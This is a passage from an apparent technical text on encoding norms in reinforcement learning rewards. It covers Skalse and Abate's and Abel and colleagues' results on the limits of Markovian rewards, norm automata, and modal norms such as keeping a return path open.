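The threshold can be very high if a policy carries only a small risk of violation. Suppose driving earns a car 90 points more than staying in the garage and adds one collision per thousand journeys. Then $\Delta = 90$ and $\delta = 0.001$, so the threshold is 90,000 points per collision. The car never drives if the penalty is above this threshold, and it drives and accepts the collisions if the penalty is below it. A car that is willing to drive at all therefore trades some risk of collision for reward. Traffic law also tolerates some risk, since it forbids careless driving rather than every action that might end in a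 crash. A designer can imitate this by attaching the large penalty to careless acts, such as following too closely, which the car can avoid with certainty.

A high penalty can produce the same behaviour as a strict prohibition, but its effect depends on the value of the car's errand, while a prohibition's does not. If the next errand is worth ten times as much, $\Delta$ may rise and the old penalty may no longer be enough.

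Prices also differ from sanctions in that someone who has paid a price owes nothing more, whereas someone who has broken a norm may still have to apologise or repair the damage. A separate penalty for not doing so, like the pacifist merchant's penalty for not unloading, preserves this difference.

### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that the budget and the penalty are different goals. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. If the goal combines several objectives, the reward must be equivalent to a weighted sum of them.

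One of Skalse and Abate's examples is equivalent to a cost budget. It ranks policies within the budget by task return, highest first. Policies that exceed the budget come below all of these, ranked by cost, lowest first. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward produces this order, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already satisfies the budget.

Three policies are enough to show the problem. Let the budget be 1.

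| Policy | Task return | Violations | Rank under the budget | Total under a penalty $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | $0$ |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 | $10 - p$ |
| C | 20 | 2 | 3 | $20 - 2p$ |

The penalty has to be below 10 to rank B above A and above 10 to rank A above C, so no single penalty gives both rankings. At exactly 10, all three policies have the same total. Lagrangian relaxation also gives a multiplier of 10. The relaxed problem has the correct optimal value of 10, but the multiplier alone gives the agent no reason to choose B over C.

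Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a strict ranking of objectives. Their result is compatible with the theorem on ordered restraining bolts, which guarantees penalties that enforce a strict ranking of norms, because those penalties only have to make the right policies optimal and don't have to rank every inferior policy correctly. Skalse and Abate note that a reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy chooses its action from the current state alone.

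They consider the full order more informative because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in complex environments. Among suboptimal policies, an agent under penalties may prefer one with more violations of the higher-ranked norm if it earns enough reward elsewhere. The distinction matters little in a small game like the Travelling Merchant, where the agent can find the optimal policy, but more for the neural networks in the Pac-Man study, which still committed some violations they could have avoided.

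None of this makes budgets or rankings unlearnable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms designed for each of these goals.

### Norms that depend on memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that some tasks have no suitable reward even with only one objective. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an order over policies, and an order over trajectories. For each, they found environments with tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

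A rule of fairness shows why. A carer hands out one treat in the morning and one in the afternoon, and each of two children, Ann and Ben, should get one. The reward may depend only on the time of day and on which child gets the treat. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the rewards for giving the morning treat to Ann or Ben, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ those for the afternoon. Then

$$(m_A + n_B) + (m_B + n_A) = (m_A + n_A) + (m_B + n_B).$$

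The left-hand side adds up the two fair policies and the right-hand side the two unfair ones. The sums are equal, so the fair policies cannot both be better than both unfair ones.

A norm automaton removes the difficulty because its state records which child got the morning treat, so it can register a violation if the same child gets the next one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an ordinary reward cannot express an order of this kind, but that linear temporal logic and reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, can. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that adding state can resolve this type of counterexample.

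Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, there were some sets for which no reward made all the acceptable policies, and no others, optimal. However, random sets are not typical norms, and the agent did not have an automaton's memory.

Memory is also necessary if repeated violations should count for more than their sum. Suppose a designer wants ten violations in one run to be worse than one violation in each of ten runs. Squaring the number of violations in each run would give totals of 100 and 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a reward on the same states and actions can only rescale the total or add a constant to it, so it cannot square the total. An automaton that counts earlier violations can give each new one a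 larger penalty, but it makes the product MDP larger.

Automata do not help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Some norms concern such differences. For example, a guard ought to be ready to open the emergency exit in a fire, even if no fire ever breaks out. Without a fire, a guard who would open it and one who would not leave the same trace, so they incur the same cost. The designer can include fire drills in training so that the agent actually encounters the situation.

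### Norms about what the agent remains able to do

Other norms require an agent to keep a possibility open without using it. A driver should be able to stop within the distance they can see, and a shopkeeper should keep the fire exit usable. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they depend on what could happen as well as what does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. The agent does not have to go back, so a trace in which it never returns may comply.

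They prove that for every modal task and every environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. But no single reward does so in all environments, unless the task depends on the environment only superficially. Abel and colleagues likewise show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Suppose a robot must never enter a room it cannot leave. The cellar door opens from both sides in one building but locks behind anyone who enters in another. The buildings have the same states and actions, and differ only in what happens when the robot tries to leave the cellar. Entering the cellar should have a cost only in the second building, so neither including nor omitting that cost works for both. Waiting to see whether the robot gets out does not help, because a robot that chooses to stay in a cellar it could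 leave has broken no norm.

Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic has the same limitation, because its formulas describe only what happens along a run. Computation tree logic can express what is possible from a given state, but a norm automaton that reads a single trace cannot check such a formula.

A designer who knows the environment can put the missing fact into the labels. To find the states from which the robot can return, a program begins with the starting state and adds every state in which some action may lead to one already on the list. It repeats this until nothing changes. The program then adds the label `can_return` to those states, and the norm becomes an ordinary prohibition with the violation specification

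$$\Diamond\neg\mathit{can\_return}.$$

The designer also has to decide whether "able" means that the robot has some chance of returning or that it can return with certainty, since the two meanings give different labels when doors sometimes jam.

The search is fast on a small map, but it requires knowing at least which transitions are possible. Skalse and Abate object that building a reward in this way defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. If the robot moves to another building, the designer has to recompute the labels. A budget does not remove this problem, because it adds up the same costs as a penalty, and these are charged for the wrong rooms until the labels are corrected.

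Avoidability also depends on what the agent could have done, but an ordinary penalty handles it. Although the charge for avoidable violations, $e(s,a)$, changes with the map, its total differs from the violation count only by $d^*$, which is the same for every policy on a given map. An agent that minimises violations therefore also minimises avoidable violations, without knowing $d^*$. A budget has to change with the map because it sets a threshold, and whether a policy meets that threshold depends on $d^*$.
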